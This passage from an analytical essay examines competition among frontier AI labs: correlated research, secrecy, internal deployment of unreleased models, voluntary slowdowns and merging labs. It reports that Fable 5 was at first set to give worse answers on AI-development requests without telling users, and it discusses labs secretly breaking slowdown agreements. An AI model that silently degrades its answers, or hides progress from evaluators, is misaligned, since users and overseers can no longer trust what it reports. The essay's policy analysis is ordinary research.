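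Two pairs of announcements are a very small sample, and people notice pairs more than results that only one lab has. For example, OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks. If Anthropic's models couldn't do the same at the time, OpenAI had a lead that counting pairs would miss. A fair count would need a list of hard problems chosen in advance and the date each lab first solved each one.

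The weaknesses in cryptography were found by models that neither company had released, so no public score showed that the ability existed. OpenAI had also shown o3's results months before it released the model, so Google may have led only among public releases during its 16 days in first place in spring 2025. The size of Mythos Preview's lead also depends on which date is used. When it was announced in April, it was one or two months ahead of the trend across all labs. Fable 5, which brought similar general ability to the public in June, was only half a point above that trend, or about two weeks ahead.

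## Do shared methods, secrecy and agreements reduce the number of real competitors?

Five labs that make similar choices may explore only a few more approaches than two independent labs would. Secrecy can keep rivals from copying a discovery or even noticing it, and labs that agree to slow down or merge deliberately compete less. Some of these changes shorten leads without making jumps smaller.

### How many separate attempts?

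A formula adjusts the number of labs for how similar they are. If N labs' attempts have an average correlation of r, the *effective number of searchers* is N/(1 + (N − 1)r). The correlation is 0 when one lab's results don't help predict another's, and 1 when all the labs do well or badly together.

| Labs | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
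| 10 | 10 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

With a correlation r of 0.5, five labs count as 1.7 independent searchers and ten count as 1.8. Adding more labs can never raise the total above 1/r, which is two here. A hundred labs with a correlation of 0.5 count for less than five labs with a correlation of 0.2.

The formula comes from averaging correlated quantities. When results are independent, good and bad luck partly cancel, so the average of five results varies much less than a single result. Shared luck doesn't cancel, so the average of correlated results varies more. The formula gives the number of independent results whose average would vary as much as that of the correlated ones. It is only a rough guide to discovery, which depends on the best attempt rather than the average. Even if five labs agreed about almost everything, an odd project at one of them could find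 what the others missed.

Correlation also shortens leads. In the earlier bell-curve example with five labs, r = 0.5 would cut the expected gap between the best two from two months to 1.4, because shared luck moves every lab by the same amount. But adding labs doesn't smooth out jumps caused by shared luck. If all the labs depend on the same new chip or published idea, they jump together when it arrives.

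The frontier labs build on the Transformer, use the same few kinds of chip and aim for high scores on the same benchmarks. Researchers who change employers take their habits with them. Nobody has measured r for AI labs, so we can't use the table to work out how many searchers they are equivalent to.

AI systems that do research could make the labs more alike. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) compared ideas generated by AI with papers by human researchers in the same areas, using five agent systems and five language models. The AI ideas were less varied, with an average breadth of 0.554 on the study's scale, compared with 0.599 for the human papers. This was true in 11 of 12 scientific fields, all except mathematics. The 7.5 percent difference is small, and labs could make up for it by having their systems try many more ideas.

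A lab that uses its own model for research mainly makes its own projects more alike. Projects at different labs become more alike only if the labs' models tend to suggest the same ideas, which is plausible because the models are trained on much of the same published research. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) cites an experiment in which ChatGPT made individual people's stories more creative but also more similar to one another. In the same way, each lab's research plan could improve while the field as a whole tries fewer things.

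Variety is useful only if the unusual attempts might work. *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) cites backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, as an advance that grew out of earlier efforts to keep AI research diverse. It also warns that some academics may differ from the mainstream only because they lack the skills or equipment to use the best techniques. Adding a lab like that would lower r but contribute little to the search.

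### Hiding the method and hiding the result

A lab can keep its method secret but announce its result, or it can hide both. In the earlier race between five labs, the winner's expected lead was 1.2 months if rivals could copy its method in six months. If hiding the method means copying takes 12 months, the expected lead grows to two months. If the winner hides the result as well, rivals don't know there is anything to copy, and the expected lead grows to six months.

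In this example, hiding the method adds less than a month to the lead, and hiding the result adds another four months. Hiding the result also keeps investors from funding a promising approach while it is still weak, which Christiano expected them to do.

Announcing a result gives rivals valuable information, even without technical details. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because rivals put much more effort into a goal once they know it can be reached. Methods can also spread when researchers gossip or move to another lab.

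Secrecy about results may be hard to maintain. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) asked researchers whether labs would keep models that can do AI research to themselves. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected labs to keep such models internal and a fifth expected public release. The researchers also named pressures against secrecy, including the need for revenue, leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting about new capabilities.

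One such leak came in November 2026. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, who said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. A rival could learn from this that better models were possible, but not how to build them. If most leaks are like this one, they undo the kind of secrecy that protected the winner most in the race example.

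### The best model and the best released model

Epoch AI's index measures lead times from a model's public release, but a lab can use its model long before then. Anthropic's Mythos Preview is an unusually well-documented case. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), staff began using an early version on February 24, 2026, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage the company's own systems. Anthropic announced the model 42 days later and offered it only to selected partners because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Everyone else had to wait for Claude Fable 5, released on June 9, 105 days after the internal launch.

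Anthropic's staff started using Mythos Preview 42 days before the company announced it, a wait about as long as the median lead between public models. This delay makes it harder to say how quickly OpenAI caught up. GPT-5.5 Pro came out 16 days after the announcement, but 58 days after Anthropic's staff had started using Mythos Preview. Neither figure is the true lead, since OpenAI's staff had probably been using GPT-5.5 Pro before its release too.

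Steady internal progress can look like a jump from outside. Suppose a lab's best internal model improves by one point a month, and the lab normally releases each model three months after finishing it. The lab then releases nothing for a year, after which it releases its newest model without the usual delay. The lab's best public score rises by 15 points in one day, 12 from the year without releases and 3 from the skipped delay, although its staff never saw more than one point of progress in a month.

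A single rival that kept releasing equally good models would prevent this, because the public record would keep rising during the year. The risk is greater when all the leading labs withhold their best models at the same time. Mills reports a debate at Anthropic and OpenAI, and among other AI researchers, about whether to stop releasing frontier models and use them only internally. If both companies did that, their models could keep improving while the public record stood still or rose only as fast as weaker labs improved.

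Outsiders would still see some results. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. Rivals can learn a lot from the proof about the model's mathematical ability, but little about how well it writes software or does AI research. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that the capabilities of the best unreleased models may be especially hard to assess.

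A lab can also release a weaker version and keep the full model. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views* expected labs to train a large model, keep it private and distil it into cheaper ones for customers. The large model would be expensive to run, and rivals could use its outputs to train their own. The public would then see a series of smaller models, and how much each improved on the last would depend partly on what the lab chose to sell.

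Anthropic already limits one use of its public models that could help rivals catch up. The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 describes filters that detect requests related to frontier AI development, such as designing AI chips or the software that spreads a training run over many machines. In Anthropic's apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers these requests instead. Anthropic says it doesn't want to speed up other developers who may lack comparable safeguards. At first, Anthropic had Fable 5 give worse answers without telling the user. Developers objected strongly, as *Behold Mythos!* reports, and Anthropic made the restriction visible within two days.

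As a result, Anthropic's researchers can use a stronger model for AI research than its customers can. OpenAI has strong models of its own, so the filters mainly hurt smaller labs and universities. The advantage was probably modest in June, when Anthropic judged the model to be much worse than its own engineers at AI research. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by November the company had said AI was speeding up its research enough to cross a threshold it had set for "dramatically" faster progress.

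A lab with a good unreleased model could use it to build a better one while public scores still showed a close race. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes internal use as "upstream" of public models, because a lab's private choices about using AI for research determine which models it can release later, and when.

### Slowing down on purpose

Some labs have voluntarily started to compete less fiercely. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive argues that AI companies must slow down enough to develop the technology safely. He thinks stopping completely would be neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

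Anthropic took three steps of its own. It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted the training delay.

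Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about 40 percent of a typical lead of three and a half months. But Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that delaying a training run by six weeks postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He thinks the model behind this figure slightly underestimates the effect.

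The estimate is so low because Anthropic's research continues during the delay. The delay could even make the next model a larger improvement over the previous one. If a lab normally trains a new model every four months and waits an extra six weeks, the next model can include five and a half months of new methods instead of four.

Outsiders also can't easily tell how much the pause slowed Anthropic. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause. Anthropic also moved more than 100 staff from other work to safety and security, after moving dozens in earlier months. These transfers are harder to explain as part of a normal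 development cycle.

The pause on releases affects the public record more than Anthropic's internal progress. It lengthens the time between finishing a model and releasing it, so the first release afterwards may look like a jump. The 14-day wait does slow research, because it delays using each new model to build the next. Lifland estimates that keeping the wait throughout the transition to much more powerful AI would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

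Amodei proposes a law requiring a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Lifland estimates that this would delay the two milestones by about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) calls the 14-day version hopelessly inadequate. Häggström assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude would take AI to a critical level, in which case the 14-day waits would add up to 12 weeks.

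A lab that slows down alone gives its rivals time to catch up. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research.

If every lab slowed down under the same rule, the effect on jumps would depend on the rule. Suppose no lab may train a model above a certain level for a year. Labs that are four months behind reach the limit while the leaders wait, so the leads disappear. But if all the labs keep looking for better methods, they can apply a year's discoveries at once when the limit ends, and the best available capability jumps. If the rule limited research compute instead, the labs would accumulate fewer discoveries. Lifland prefers such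 limits to rules that block models until their safety improves, though not for this reason.

An agreement also makes cheating more valuable. If four labs stop for a year and a fifth secretly continues, the fifth gains up to a year's lead, far more than any lab has held since 2024. Amodei and Lifland both support giving independent evaluators roughly the same access as a lab's employees, which would make cheating harder to hide. The evaluators could also warn a government about a large unreleased advance, but rivals and investors still might not learn of it.

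### One project instead of several

Governments could go further and merge the leading labs into one national or international project. The main argument for merging is that a project without close rivals has less reason to hurry, so it could test each model for as long as necessary and release it in stages. Its researchers could also share every discovery immediately, so no team would build up a private stock of them.

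One argument against merging the labs is that a single project may follow a single plan. The more similar the labs already are, the less variety a merger would remove. With a correlation of 0.5, five labs are equivalent to about 1.7 independent searchers, so replacing them with one loses 0.7. With a correlation of 0.1, they are equivalent to about 3.6, and the loss is 2.6. A merged project could reduce the loss by funding teams with competing approaches, but the same leaders would still decide which teams to fund.

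Merging labs would not make any discovery smaller, and it could give the merged project a much longer lead over everyone outside it. In the earlier example of 100 research projects divided among four equal labs, the first lab to find the improvement stayed ahead for eight months on average. If one organisation ran 90 of the projects and found the improvement first, outsiders running the other ten would need 60 months on average to find it, unless they could copy it.

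A merged project would also face less pressure to reveal its progress. Four competing labs lose customers if they keep their best models private, but a government project might not have any customers. It could introduce progress more gradually than competing labs would, or work in secret for years and then reveal a very large advance. The size of the jumps the public saw would depend on the project's leaders, and outsiders would have no comparable model to check their claims against.

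A national project would still have foreign rivals. Amodei writes that American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so an American project could slow down by about that much before losing its lead. Pooling the labs' compute and discoveries might lengthen the lead, but it could also persuade China to put more effort into catching up. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than any American lead could provide.

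An *international* project could slow down for longer, because its strongest potential rivals would be members. That would also leave nobody outside the project who could quickly match a discovery. A country that left with the project's methods could start close to the frontier. Lifland would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate an international agreement to slow down, which doesn't require a merger. Separate labs under such an agreement could still pursue different ideas, but other countries would have to inspect every lab.
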